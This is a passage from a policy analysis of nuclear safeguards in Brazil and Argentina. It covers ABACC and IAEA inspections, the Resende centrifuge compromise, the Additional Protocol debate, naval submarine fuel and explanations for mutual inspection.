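Squassoni and Fite give the fullest account of the compromise, though they say only what its terms appear to have been. Brazil could cover the bearings in the first module, a group of four cascades, but had to redesign the casings of later centrifuges. Presumably the new casings would hide the bearings, so the panels would no longer be needed. The IAEA added surveillance at the points where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades. Those points matter because an operator could put the enriched product back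 through the same machines without changing any pipes, but would have to reconnect the cylinders there to do it.

The IAEA accepted that it would not see the machines in the first module, and Brazil gave up the idea that inspectors needed to know only what went in and out. Washington had pressed Brazil to allow full access because it feared Iran would use a refusal as an excuse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*, although American officials also said publicly that the two countries were not comparable. The worry was fair, since panels hide the same things in any country. Other governments could accept them more easily in Brazil partly because they trusted its intentions.

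Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006 (Morrison, *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*). The inspectorates still train specially for it. In December 2025, six inspectors from ABACC and six from the IAEA took a joint course on Brazil's enrichment plants, held partly at Resende. Some of the speakers came from the Navy's technology centre and the plant's owner (ABACC, 2025).

### What inspectors can establish without seeing the machines

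The table lists the main ways of cheating at such a plant. The analysis is general because the detailed inspection plan for Resende is confidential.

| What an operator might do | What could reveal it | Where the check is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Remove declared uranium | Weighing and sampling the cylinders, then closing the balance | Losses smaller than the measurement error |
| Enrich declared uranium too far | Gas samples, cameras where gas enters and leaves, traces on surfaces | A change that the operator makes and reverses between visits |
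| Feed in undeclared uranium | A check of pipes and valves, surface traces, surprise visits | Connections hidden behind the panels |
| Install better machines than declared | Comparing the declared capacity with the plant's output | Machines that deliberately run below their capacity |
| Enrich uranium at a secret plant elsewhere | Nothing at the declared plant | Inspectors need wider rights to search |

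Surface samples help most with the second and third rows. Tiny amounts of uranium escape from the equipment and settle as dust. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and a laboratory can measure the enrichment of single particles. A particle at 60% in a plant declared to stay below 5% would need to be explained. Inspectors can take these samples without seeing inside a centrifuge, but the panels may keep them from the most revealing surfaces.

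Secretly feeding an enrichment plant also requires undeclared uranium hexafluoride gas. When Squassoni and Fite wrote, Brazil still sent its uranium abroad for conversion into hexafluoride and had only a pilot conversion plant under construction, so a cheat would have needed a hidden source of gas as well as hidden pipes. This made the settlement safer in Brazil than it would have been in a country with a large conversion industry, though the advantage shrinks if Brazil converts more of its own uranium.

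The fourth row is the most awkward because it concerns what Brazil was protecting. Machines that are 30% more efficient than inspectors assume need about 23% less time for the same work, so a breakout expected to take ten weeks would take less than eight. Squassoni and Fite note that nobody outside could know the plant's actual efficiency. Observing normal operation does not reveal it, because the machines might be able to do more work than they are doing. Inspectors could be confident that nobody was misusing the plant and still be wrong about how much warning they would have of a breakout.

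### Sampling the gas

The samples taken at an enrichment plant are usually uranium hexafluoride gas. Traditionally, inspectors collect the gas in a small metal container and ship it as it is. This is hazardous because the gas reacts with moisture in the air to produce hydrogen fluoride, which is toxic and corrosive.

In the ABACC-Cristallini method, inspectors let the gas flow over pellets of alumina, an oxide of aluminium. The uranium reacts on the pellets' surface and stays there as a solid. The laboratory dissolves it and measures the share of uranium-235 as it would with any other sample. The main benefits are safety and convenience, since nobody has to ship a container of reactive gas. Inspectors learn no more about the machines than they would from a gas sample.

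ABACC still needed years to bring the method into use. The IAEA and laboratories in Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Belgium and France tested it, and ASTM International, an American standards body, certified it. ABACC's inspectors first used it in a routine inspection of an enrichment plant in 2024. That year ABACC and the IAEA were still discussing what the IAEA would need to approve it for routine use. Until the IAEA approves it, the two agencies cannot fully share this part of the work, and joint inspections gain little from the method.

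### Drawing a line around the secret

Under the Quadripartite Agreement, a state may ask for a special accounting area around any step in a plant that involves sensitive technology. The operator keeps the machinery inside the area private, while inspectors measure everything that enters or leaves and check that nothing gets in or out by another route.

The method works for uranium because centrifuges neither create nor destroy it. Whatever goes in must come out or still be inside, so an inspector who knows how much enters and leaves can work out how much remains without knowing how the machine separates the atoms. The method also requires inspectors to examine every pipe and opening, confirm that the layout still matches the plans, and return without giving the operator enough warning to reverse any changes. Brazil first offered tests on the uranium entering and leaving, which covered the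 declared openings but gave the IAEA no way to confirm that there were no others. Brazil and the IAEA reached a settlement when Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves.

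## Has the system worked, and what can it not see?

ABACC's inspectors began work in 1992, and the agency has never publicly reported a breach by Brazil or Argentina. This record does not by itself prove that ABACC kept the two countries from building the bomb, though admirers often treat it as proof. That conclusion combines three claims that need different evidence: that nobody has diverted declared nuclear material, that neither country has built a weapon, and that ABACC is the reason.

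### The record on declared material

The claim about declared material has the best support, because two inspectorates have separately reached the same conclusion. According to a paper defending Brazil's submarine programme, published by the United Nations for an NPT review conference, the IAEA found "no indication of the diversion of declared nuclear material" in Brazil in every year up to its 2021 report. ABACC reached the same conclusion about both countries for 2024. It also reports that it completed its whole inspection plan despite Covid-19 restrictions.

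These findings are meaningful because the plants in both countries are small enough that a large theft would stand out from measurement error. But outsiders cannot check the findings. The Quadripartite Agreement, as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, requires the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential and lets its governing board publish even a summary only if the countries concerned agree. A foreign government that wants to know how many discrepancies the inspectors found, and how they explained them, has to rely on the two agencies' judgement.

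The finding also covers only "declared" material, meaning material that Brazil has reported. The IAEA reaches a broader conclusion for South Korea, which has an Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors wider access. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*, the IAEA has concluded every year since 2007 that all nuclear material in South Korea "remained in peaceful activities".

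### Neither country built a weapon

Neither country has tested a nuclear explosive, and neither had a stock of weapon-grade material when inspections began. To have a weapon today, either would have needed undeclared fissile material from before 1991 or a plant that nobody has found.

A country can hide nuclear weapons. South Africa secretly built six and dismantled them before it accepted full IAEA safeguards in 1991. The IAEA then had to reconstruct years of production from operating records to check that the declared stock was complete. The same check would be harder in Brazil, where the nuclear commission's sensitive files reportedly vanished in 1990. But South Africa had run an enrichment plant for over a decade to make its bomb material. Brazil and Argentina had only small plants, so the amount of undeclared material from those years is probably small. It is very unlikely that either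 country has a hidden weapon.

### Did ABACC cause the restraint?

By the time the first Argentine inspector entered a Brazilian plant, the two governments had already opened their secret plants to each other, and Brazil had closed the Cachimbo test site. ABACC cannot have caused these decisions, because they came before it existed. On this view, the agency recorded restraint that both governments had already chosen.

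The fact that neither country has built a bomb is only weak evidence that ABACC worked. Suppose that, without ABACC, there had been a 5% chance that one of them would build a bomb over thirty years, and that an effective ABACC would have cut this to 2%. Thirty years without a bomb would then be 98% likely if ABACC was effective and 95% likely if it made no difference. Someone who began at even odds would, after those thirty years, put the odds that ABACC had helped at about 51 to 49. If the original risk had been 40%, and ABACC had still cut it to 2%, the odds would rise to about 62 to 38. The record is good evidence for ABACC only if the danger was high to begin with, and most historians who have studied the two programmes think it was low.

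ABACC's defenders have a better argument, which is that inspections continued through political crises after 1991. Restraint in 1990 was the policy of two presidents, and a successor could have reversed it. Collor resigned in December 1992 during his impeachment, when ABACC had been inspecting for less than a year. His successor, Itamar Franco, kept the system and was in office when the Quadripartite Agreement took effect in 1994. Inspections also continued through Argentina's crisis at the end of 2001, when the country defaulted on its debts and went through several presidents in two weeks.

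The inspections also continued when politicians said alarming things. In 2009 José Alencar, Brazil's vice-president, argued publicly that a nuclear weapon would be a valuable deterrent. A similar remark by a former Brazilian minister in 1985 had helped persuade Argentina to propose a regional inspection body. This time Argentina already had inspectors who regularly visited Brazil's enrichment plants and could tell it whether anything there had changed. In 2024 relations between the presidents were poor again because Javier Milei had called Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva corrupt and a communist, but ABACC carried out every planned inspection that year.

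These episodes suggest that a neighbour who heard a threatening speech or watched a crisis unfold could check the facts before reacting. They do not prove that ABACC prevented a weapon, because none of the later governments seems to have wanted one. The IAEA could have provided some of this reassurance by itself after 1994, but it is much less certain that Brazil would have let it into the Navy's centrifuge plants without ABACC alongside. ABACC's main effect may therefore have been to make full inspection acceptable.

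### What the accounts leave out

Accounting at a declared plant can show that the plant's uranium is still there, but it cannot reveal a secret plant with its own uranium, machines and staff. The accounts at Resende would still balance if such a plant existed, because none of its uranium would appear in them.

Such a plant would need uranium from outside the accounts, possibly from ore, which ordinary accounting does not cover. The Quadripartite Agreement requires the countries to tell the IAEA about ore they import or export, but not ore they mine and keep at home, and Brazil has its own uranium deposits. Making enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 6 tonnes of natural uranium, which a mine producing 300 tonnes a year would yield in roughly a week.

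The cheating state would still have to turn that uranium into hexafluoride gas, build centrifuges and find people to run them. Each step might leave traces, but inspectors have to be allowed to look for them. In 2004, the year its Additional Protocol took effect, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier. The country had been under full safeguards since the 1970s, but ordinary inspections had not detected the experiment.

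Full safeguards let the IAEA ask for a "special inspection" outside the usual places if it thinks a state's information is inadequate. It has very rarely done so, because a request amounts to a public accusation.

### Why neither country has signed the Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol makes wider access routine, so a request for it no longer implies suspicion. A state that accepts the protocol must report its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, and its nuclear research, even research done without nuclear material. Inspectors can visit and take surface samples at undeclared buildings on a nuclear site, and at other places they have questions about, normally with 24 hours' notice. The state may cover sensitive equipment during a visit, much as Brazil did at Resende, as long as the inspectors can still get the answer they need.

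Brazil has objected to further restrictions on grounds of fairness and secrecy. In its 2008 National Defence Strategy, the government refused any addition to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear-armed states had made progress on disarmament. This repeats the old complaint that the treaty treats states unequally, which is stronger because disarmament has been slow. The refusal is still a bargaining position, and it doesn't help a neighbour find out whether Brazil has an undeclared plant.

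The secrecy argument applies mainly to the Navy's centrifuges and its submarine reactor. Brazil could answer that even a visit with the equipment partly covered may reveal something to a competitor, and that inspectors could ask to see the workshops that make centrifuge parts. Brazil would lose some secrecy, though the Resende settlement suggests the two sides could keep the loss small.

Defenders of the present system also argue that ABACC gives extra assurance because two agencies inspect each country. That is true of declared sites, but a second set of inspectors visiting the same plants adds little to the search for secret ones. ABACC does help informally. After three decades of shared inspections and training courses, specialists in each country know many of their counterparts in the other, and they might notice if centrifuge engineers suddenly disappeared from their usual jobs. No one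 can measure how likely this is, and it is a poor substitute for a right of access.

Analysts usually attribute Argentina's position to its reluctance to sign without Brazil. If Argentina signed alone, the IAEA would have wider rights in Argentina than in Brazil. Each country's refusal therefore makes it easier for the other to refuse.

The IAEA wants as many states as possible to adopt the protocol, because without it the agency cannot draw a well-founded conclusion about a whole country. Many of its members agree. At a board meeting in November 2025, Japan's delegate called full safeguards together with the Additional Protocol "the current verification standard" (Shimizu, 2025, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*).

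As of 2026, neither government had changed its position. Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who runs the Brazilian Navy's nuclear programme, repeated his opposition to the protocol in a BBC interview in March, published in Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026). He said Brazil could not negotiate over or accept anything that compromised its defence. Rabello speaks for the Navy, not the foreign ministry, but the Navy has the most to protect, and without its consent the government would find it hard to accept the protocol.

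In 2026, the IAEA's safeguards record for Argentina listed the Quadripartite Agreement but no Additional Protocol, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor was urging the country to conclude one. Argentina has a new reason to consider it. Milei has aligned the country closely with the United States, and their nuclear cooperation agreement expires in October 2027. Officials from both countries discussed export controls and safeguards verification in Washington in February, according to Infobae's *Argentina y Estados Unidos ratificaron su cooperación bilateral* (2026). El Litoral's *El Gobierno prepara la firma sobre un acuerdo de cooperación nuclear* reported that Argentina's government hoped to sign a replacement before the end of 2026.

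American law requires full safeguards for such an agreement but not the Additional Protocol. The United States can still ask for the Protocol, as it did in its 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates. If it demanded the same of Argentina, Argentina would have to choose between keeping an important supplier and continuing to align its policy with Brazil's.

### The suppliers' rule of 2011

Brazil and Argentina were in a strong position to refuse an Additional Protocol because both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus. During the 2000s several members wanted to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to states with an Additional Protocol. That rule would have shut out Brazil and Argentina, but the group could not adopt it without their consent.

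In June 2011 the group agreed on a compromise. The buyer must have full safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", must be applying suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA that include a regional system of accounting and control. The IAEA's board must have approved the arrangement. The rule was written to fit ABACC, though it does not name the agency. Euratom is the other obvious regional system that could qualify, but its members already have Additional Protocols and so do not need this alternative.

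Supporters of ABACC read the rule as recognition that the Quadripartite Agreement is an acceptable alternative to the protocol. The text only partly supports this reading, since the words "pending this" imply that the protocol is still the eventual goal. The rule also does not affect how much inspectors can see. Exporters accepted ABACC's arrangement as a condition of trade, and the IAEA did not change its verdict on either country as a result. The exemption did not oblige anyone to sell, and it has modest practical value for Brazil, which already makes its own centrifuges. But it spared both countries from a rule that would have grouped them with states under suspicion.

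### Fuel that goes to sea

Brazil's nuclear-powered submarine creates a different gap, which the agreements allow. A submarine is away from port for weeks, its reactor is a military secret, and its fuel is enriched uranium that would otherwise be under constant inspection.

Most full safeguards agreements let a state withdraw such fuel from inspection. Under Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement, however, "special procedures" replace the ordinary ones while the fuel is in use for propulsion. This wording suits Brazil, which regards its submarine as a peaceful use of nuclear energy. It also lets the IAEA argue that its responsibility for the material never lapses.

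A country that wants to use the article must notify the IAEA through ABACC and promise not to use the material for explosives. The country and the IAEA then agree on when the special procedures begin and end. The ordinary procedures return as soon as the fuel goes to any other nuclear activity. Throughout, the country must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material. The arrangement must not require the IAEA's approval of the military activity or give the IAEA classified knowledge of it.

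These provisions leave the central difficulty unsolved, because being told a quantity is different from measuring it. Inspectors can normally check a shipment by visiting the customer. But if a fuel factory reports sending 500 kg of uranium to the Navy and inspectors cannot look inside the reactor, a false report would be much harder to discover.

A hypothetical submarine core with 500 kg of uranium enriched to 19% would contain 95 kg of uranium-235, more than one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. A state that diverted the fuel could enrich it further to get enough for about three weapons, with less than a tenth of the enrichment work needed to start from natural uranium. It would first have to take the fuel apart and convert it back into gas, which would give its neighbours a little more time. Not every naval reactor uses fuel enriched to this level, but South Korea plans to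 use uranium enriched up to 20% in its submarines.

### Brazil's submarine in 2026

Brazil's nuclear submarine project began in 1979 and took its present form under a 2008 agreement with France. Since 2008, the government has spent about 40 billion reais on the submarine programme, including the cost of four conventional submarines. The launch date has slipped from 2024 to 2033 and then to 2037, which Rabello blames on irregular funding. He justifies the expense by the boat's speed, since a diesel-electric submarine might need 15 days to get from southern Brazil to a threat off the north coast and a nuclear one three or four. The boat will carry only conventional torpedoes.

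The Navy is assembling a land-based prototype of the reactor at Iperó, beside its centrifuge centre. Rabello told the BBC that he wanted the reactor running within five years and construction of the submarine's hull to start in 2027. By September 2026 the state engineering company NUCLEP had finished its share of a test section of the hull, which lets engineers check materials and welding before building the real hull (Petronotícias, *A NUCLEP dá um passo a frente para a construção do submarino*). A month earlier, Brazil's nuclear regulator and the Navy had formed a working group on licensing the maintenance centre and the systems that handle the fuel (O Tempo, *ANSN e Marinha criam grupo de trabalho para licenciamento de submarino nuclear*, 2026).

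The submarine's fuel will come from Brazil's own plants. Kassenova, Florentino and Spektor, in a study of Brazil's nuclear programme, list industrial production of naval fuel among its planned expansions. So far the Navy has enriched only small quantities of uranium, and its officers acknowledge that the submarine requires more. If a plant enriches any of this uranium beyond 5%, the limit on routine IAEA inspection there will be much higher. Inspectors could then watch the work much more closely than they do now, up to the point where the fuel leaves ordinary safeguards.

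### The talks with the IAEA

Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin talks under Article 13. It submitted a proposal in May 2022, and that autumn the IAEA visited the sites involved and responded with its own. In *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2024), IAEA director general Rafael Grossi describes the agency's aim as reaching a credible conclusion that none of the material has gone to weapons.

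According to Estadão's *Brasil não abre mão de sigilo de reator de submarino* (2023), the IAEA intended to inspect Brazil's submarine reactor as it inspects civilian plants, which Brazil opposed. Admiral Petronio Augusto Siqueira de Aguiar, Rabello's predecessor, said that Brazil accepted inspections but wanted to protect data on what the submarine could do. He pointed out that the IAEA had never inspected such a reactor, since only nuclear-armed states had nuclear-powered submarines.

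The objection has merit, because knowing how much uranium a core contains, how enriched it is and how the fuel is arranged would help a foreign navy estimate how long and how hard the submarine can run. Inspectors need some of the same figures to close a material balance.

ABACC takes part in the talks, and Brazil sends its design information through it. This gives Argentina access to the process that no other neighbour has, though the reactor would be closed to Argentine inspectors as well as the IAEA's.

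The parties held four more meetings between May 2023 and November 2024. In September 2024 Brazil supplied new design information on the prototype, and inspectors tested a procedure for checking the building against that information without exposing sensitive parts. After reports that French help would continue, the IAEA asked France about its role. France said it was helping only with the submarine's conventional components.

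In November 2025 Japan's delegate to the IAEA's board said that the technical discussions had accelerated. The discussions had no deadline in March 2026, when Rabello spoke to the BBC. In June the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, said the IAEA was still consulting the states that planned naval propulsion. In November, Korea JoongAng Daily reported that no country had yet concluded an arrangement of this kind and that Brazil and Australia were still negotiating.

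### Ways to close the gap

The earlier the special procedures begin, the more of the fuel's life falls outside ordinary inspection. The table shows a narrow and a wide version. Brazil and the IAEA have not published their full proposals, and either proposal may fall between the two.

| Stage | Special procedures begin at the reactor | Special procedures begin at the fuel factory |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching the uranium | Ordinary inspection | Ordinary inspection |
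| Making the fuel | Ordinary inspection, with the design partly hidden | Special procedures |
| Storing new fuel | Ordinary inspection | Special procedures |
| Running the reactor | Special procedures | Special procedures |
| Storing spent fuel | Ordinary inspection | Special procedures until the fuel enters a civilian site |

The agreement's text favours the narrow version, because the special procedures apply only while the material is in use for propulsion or in the operation of a vessel, which excludes a fuel rod still in the factory. But the Navy's concern about secrecy begins before then, because anyone who measures a finished fuel element learns something about the reactor.

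Inspectors could reconcile the two by measuring the uranium while it is still powder, before it takes a revealing shape, and then tracking it with seals and cameras. They could count closed containers into the reactor building, seal the reactor once it is loaded, and count the fuel again when it comes out years later. Instruments can also show only a limited result, such as whether a container holds at least the declared amount of uranium-235, instead of the full measurement. The IAEA has offered Brazil technical measures to protect information about the fuel, though its 2024 report does not describe them.

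The IAEA is also asking Brazilian engineers to plan for inspection while they can still change the design, and it held a workshop on this in Brazil in February 2024. A camera mount or a place for a seal is easy to add at this stage but might be impossible to add to a finished naval reactor. The prototype is the easier place to start because it will stay in a building on land that inspectors can revisit.

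As a further remedy, some IAEA officials want Brazil to accept the Additional Protocol, according to Correio Braziliense. The protocol would help inspectors judge whether Brazil had a hidden plant that could enrich diverted fuel, though it would not let them into a submarine on patrol. Without such a plant, the fuel would be of little use for a weapon. Rabello's refusal rules this out for now.

Brazil cannot use Australia's solution. Australia expects to receive its submarine reactors complete from its American and British partners, so it does not need to enrich uranium or make fuel. South Korea will design its own reactors but import the enriched uranium, and a South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not supply it if the IAEA talks went badly. Brazil makes its own fuel, so no supplier can pressure it by withholding fuel.

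Any arrangement will go to the IAEA's board for what Grossi calls appropriate action, a phrase that leaves open whether the board must approve it or only take note of it. The board's members disagree about who should shape the terms. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a 2025 statement on Brazil, the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna opposed any "parallel processes" outside the IAEA's secretariat, arguing that they would expose safeguards to political pressure. China has called for a separate process in which all member states would discuss Australia's submarines.

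The negotiators need to finish the arrangement before Brazil loads fuel into the prototype reactor at Iperó, because Article 13 covers prototypes as well as submarines. On the Navy's schedule, that would be by about 2031, well before the submarine's 2037 launch date.

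## Why did both governments accept inspection by the other?

In November 1985 Brazil turned down Argentina's proposal for a system of mutual guarantees. Five years later President Collor agreed to let Argentine inspectors regularly measure the material in every Brazilian plant. Argentina's position changed less. Its diplomats had been seeking some kind of mutual check since the late 1970s, although in May 1985 they too had rejected regular inspection.

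The two governments signed their first nuclear agreement in 1980, showed each other secret plants in 1987 and 1988, and agreed to measurement only in 1990. A condition that already existed in 1980 may have been necessary for inspection, but it cannot by itself explain why inspection took another ten years.

### The return to civilian rule

Many writers credit democracy. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, attributes the reversal in nuclear policy to domestic political change and to relations that had been improving since the late 1970s. Alfonsín had his own reason to want an agreement. He took over from a junta that had murdered thousands of its citizens and lost a war, and army officers mutinied against him in 1987 and 1988. Spektor summarises scholars who argue that he expected international commitments to help him reassert his authority and control the military. An officer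 who restarted a secret programme would then be breaking Argentina's promise to Brazil as well as disobeying the president.

According to another general theory, democracies hardly ever go to war with one another. Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, applies it to nuclear weapons. On this reasoning, elections and free debate make it hard for leaders to pursue extreme policies towards another democracy. Nuclear deterrence is extreme because even a small chance of failure risks complete devastation, so two neighbouring democracies should be reluctant to base their security on it. Solingen adds that nobody had tested this reasoning systematically on nuclear policy, and she suspects that the link is weaker than people would like.

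The timing of events in South America counts against the idea that democracy led to cooperation. Generals ruled both countries when they settled the dam dispute and signed the 1980 agreement. Some scholars even think that General Figueiredo used the opening to Argentina to show his fellow officers that Brazil would return to civilian rule, which would mean that cooperation helped bring about democracy. Civilians then governed both countries for more than five years, from March 1985, without agreeing to inspection. Bandarra blames the delay on the limits that the military placed on Sarney.

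Collor was in a stronger position than Sarney. He had won a direct election, and since 1988 Brazil's constitution had allowed nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes and with the approval of Congress. Sarney had neither advantage when he put off Alfonsín's proposals. Both men were civilians, but only Collor closed the Cachimbo site and had the parallel programme dismantled. Control over the armed services therefore fits the timing much better than civilian rule does.

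### Economic opening

Solingen's own explanation is economic. She compared states in South Asia, the Korean peninsula, the Middle East and southern South America that she calls "fence-sitters" because they were reluctant to commit fully to giving up the nuclear option. Their security problems had stayed much the same for decades while their nuclear policies changed, so security alone could not explain the changes. She argues that coalitions trying to open their economies are more likely to accept a regional nuclear agreement than nationalist, inward-looking ones. In her account, accepting one tends to attract trade, aid, technology and investment, and may let a government cut swollen nuclear budgets.

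Brazil and Argentina in 1990 fit this well. Menem and Collor had both won office on promises to control inflation, and Spektor describes them as more committed to financial liberalisation than Alfonsín and Sarney. Menem considered privatising a large part of Argentina's nuclear programme, and Collor encouraged private companies to take over some of Brazil's. In March 1991, four months before they created ABACC, the two countries founded the Mercosur trade bloc with Paraguay and Uruguay. Brazil also had something specific to gain, because the United States suspected it of secret weapons work and the Commerce Department had blocked the export of fast computers that Petrobras, the state oil company, had bought.

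But the wish to open the economy cannot explain why Argentina first wanted mutual checks, because Alfonsín's government offered its guarantee system in 1985, when the economy was still largely closed. The earlier junta fits the theory even less well. From 1976 to 1981 its economy minister, José Alfredo Martínez de Hoz, cut tariffs and freed the financial markets, while the nuclear commission began the reprocessing plant at Ezeiza and worked in secret on enrichment.

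Solingen could reply that her theory concerns ruling coalitions, not ministers, and that Martínez de Hoz shared power with officers and state industries who wanted the opposite. That is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because one can usually find a nationalist faction to blame afterward.

Lack of money was a simpler economic pressure. It helps explain why the nuclear establishments were too weak to resist much by 1990, but it does not explain inspection, because a government can cut a laboratory's funding without letting its neighbour inspect it. Alfonsín and Sarney both faced collapsing economies, and Spektor thinks the changes of the 1980s could not have happened unless the military and the nuclear sector had accepted that money was short. Neither president could simply shut his programme down, so each tried to present it in a way that would reduce foreign sanctions. Finance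 ministries and some companies in both countries had also come to believe that the programmes discouraged foreign investors.

### Trust between presidents

Mallea and colleagues write that Alfonsín and Sarney "took a leap of faith by deciding to trust one another" when the dams, Argentina's enrichment announcement and the Cachimbo shafts could each have led to competition. One of the three editors, Nicholas Wheeler, studies how rival states come to trust each other. The best evidence for this view is that Alfonsín responded to news of the shafts by inviting Sarney to Pilcaniyeu.

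Wheeler's research project also produced the best reason to doubt that the leap of trust was large. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concluded that the two countries' political rivalry never became a nuclear one. If neither president seriously expected the other country to have a bomb soon, neither risked much by trusting his counterpart. Spektor also found much suspicion, recrimination and frustration in the documents, so the trust was far from complete.

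Personal trust between the presidents also poorly explains the last step, agreeing to inspection, because presidents who fully trusted each other would not need inspections. Alfonsín and Sarney never agreed to them. Menem and Collor did in November 1990, when Collor had been president for eight months and the two had no long friendship.

The visits may have had a more modest effect, setting a precedent that Collor and Menem could build on even though neither had taken part in them.

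### Engineers and diplomats

ABACC officials tend to credit the engineers. Sonia Fernández Moreno, an Argentine director of the agency, told Dunlap in 2014 that confidence grew first among the two countries' engineers and technicians, then spread to the politicians. Her Brazilian colleague Orpet Peixoto stressed that technical groups had to make the two accounting systems compatible before the presidents could decide to create the agency. Sara Kutchesfahani's 2015 book on the role of experts in non-proliferation agreements, which Bandarra uses, broadly supports this view. Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community, meaning specialists from different countries who share knowledge and a way of looking at a problem.

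Many of the engineers had trained together in Europe or the United States and kept meeting at conferences. Spektor found what he calls anecdotal evidence that they unofficially shared a good deal of information, and that neither side's scientists ever seriously thought the other wanted a bomb.

Nuclear trade increased contact between the two countries after 1980. Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge's *Argentina and Brazil* describes how Argentina traded zirconium, a metal used to encase reactor fuel, for Brazilian enriched uranium that it needed for research reactors. The Brazilian company Nuclep made parts of the pressure vessel for Argentina's third power reactor.

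The two countries' diplomats were used to working together. Carasales, quoted in Dawood and Herz's *Nuclear Governance in Latin America* (2013), recalled that the two delegations usually supported each other in international bodies, and that increasingly a single delegate spoke for both countries. According to Spektor, foreign ministry officials also felt the effects of isolation more than anyone else in government, and they worked out how the presidents could reveal the secret programmes to the public without alarming the other country.

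The engineers made inspection possible and probably much quicker to organise, but the decision came from above, and the joint agency took them by surprise. They had known one another since the early 1970s, and for most of that time some of them were running secret enrichment projects despite their friendships. They did not always favour openness either, and the head of Brazil's nuclear commission had opposed Alfonsín's visit. Fernández Moreno and Peixoto, as members of the profession, may also have been inclined to overestimate its influence.

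### Pressure from suppliers

Foreign governments had been pushing both countries towards full safeguards since the mid-1970s. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict what they sold. In 1977, the United States got West Germany to hold back technology from Brazil. That year Argentina was also arguing with the United States over whether it could buy a third power reactor and a heavy-water plant without accepting full safeguards. In the early 1980s, the US Congress debated sanctions against both countries.

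Pressure alone was not enough to bring about inspection, or it would have come about ten years earlier. The American export ban made both governments more secretive. In Brazil, pressure also made inspection harder to accept by turning it into a question of national pride, and by 1985 the foreign ministry was wary of anything that looked like a concession.

The denial of supplies may nevertheless have mattered more by 1990, because the new governments wanted more from the outside world. An export ban matters less to a general who hopes to build everything at home than to a president who is trying to attract foreign banks and manufacturers. Solingen similarly writes that the superpowers' ability to persuade other countries depended on those countries' domestic politics. On this reading, supplier pressure worked only after governments that cared about its economic effects took office.

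### Keeping outsiders at a distance

Both countries had long agreed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was unjust. In 1968 an Argentine representative at the United Nations said that all it did was "disarm the disarmed", and Brazil complained that it created a new kind of dependence on advanced countries. Dawood and Herz show that this agreement was then quite recent. In 1962 Brazil had proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone for Latin America, while Argentina, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programme, held back from supporting it. Brazil moved towards Argentina's position after the military coup of 1964.

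The autonomy argument is that the two governments inspected each other so that outsiders would have less reason to inspect them. Spektor found that officials on both sides, including the military, saw nuclear cooperation as a way to protect both countries from intrusive international rules. In the late 1970s both governments were trying either to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group or to weaken it, which required them to exchange information and agree on common positions. Their shared opposition to outside controls gave them something to discuss while they still distrusted each other over the Paraná River.

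This argument explains well why inspection took a two-country form. Dawood and Herz quote the scholars Beamont and Rubinsky, who point out that the safeguards were almost identical to those the NPT required. The difference was political. Brazil and Argentina had designed the arrangement themselves, so they could accept it without seeming to reverse their policy. Nationalists at home would have found it much harder to accept the same inspections as a condition set by Washington.

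The wish for autonomy is a weaker explanation for why the two governments accepted inspection at all. A government that mainly wanted to keep foreigners out would hardly have signed an agreement with the IAEA in the same month that ABACC was created, or have joined the NPT a few years later. In 1985, the same wish had led Brazil to reject a guarantee system because it might invite more interference.

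By 1990, though, announcements, press reports and presidential visits had left the two governments with only the details of their programmes to hide. An inspection system they designed themselves could protect those details, so their largely unchanged desire for secrecy now gave them a reason to accept inspection.

### No fear of conquest

A government that lets a neighbour inspect its nuclear plants reveals where they are, how they work and which parts would be hardest to replace. It would be reckless to give this information to a state that might invade. Several scholars therefore think that inspection was possible because neither country expected the other to attack. Spektor quotes one of them, Doyle, who says the two countries' security concerns about each other were "never overriding". Wrobel, who studied policy towards the non-proliferation treaties in Brazil, likewise concluded that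 neither an arms race nor a clear plan for a bomb lay behind Brazil's nuclear programme. Solingen doubts that explanations based on military insecurity are useful for Brazil and Argentina even as a first approximation.

Whatever fear the two countries had of each other declined after the Falklands War of 1982. Brazil, still under General Figueiredo, was officially neutral but helped Argentina. It looked after Argentine interests in London, gave the Argentine navy logistical support and made it harder for British warships to refuel on its coast. When the European Economic Community banned Argentine goods, exporters sent them through Brazilian ports. Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge call the result a "non-written alliance". Bandarra writes that both countries revised their military doctrines to concentrate on threats from outside the continent.

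Before that, Brazil had worried about Argentina's nuclear program. A secret Brazilian study in the early 1980s claimed that Argentina could make a nuclear device sooner than Brazil could. But in 1982 Brazilian intelligence agents at the embassy in Buenos Aires, who knew about Argentina's lead, concluded that it was not building a bomb, which reassured Brazil.

Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan put more weight on fear. They argue that Argentina was losing ground in the 1980s while Brazil looked likely to press ahead without any commitment to its neighbour, so Argentina tried to secure a commitment while it still could. This would explain why Argentina kept making proposals in 1985 and 1986 even though Brazil put them off. It does not explain why Brazil, which was gaining ground, agreed in 1990.

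Low fear of each other does not fully explain why the two governments accepted inspection, because it also reduced the need for it. For decades, neither country had expected the other to conquer it, and neither had inspected the other. Low fear made inspection safe enough to consider, but someone still needed another reason to want it.

### What the dates allow

The table sets the main conditions beside the three steps.

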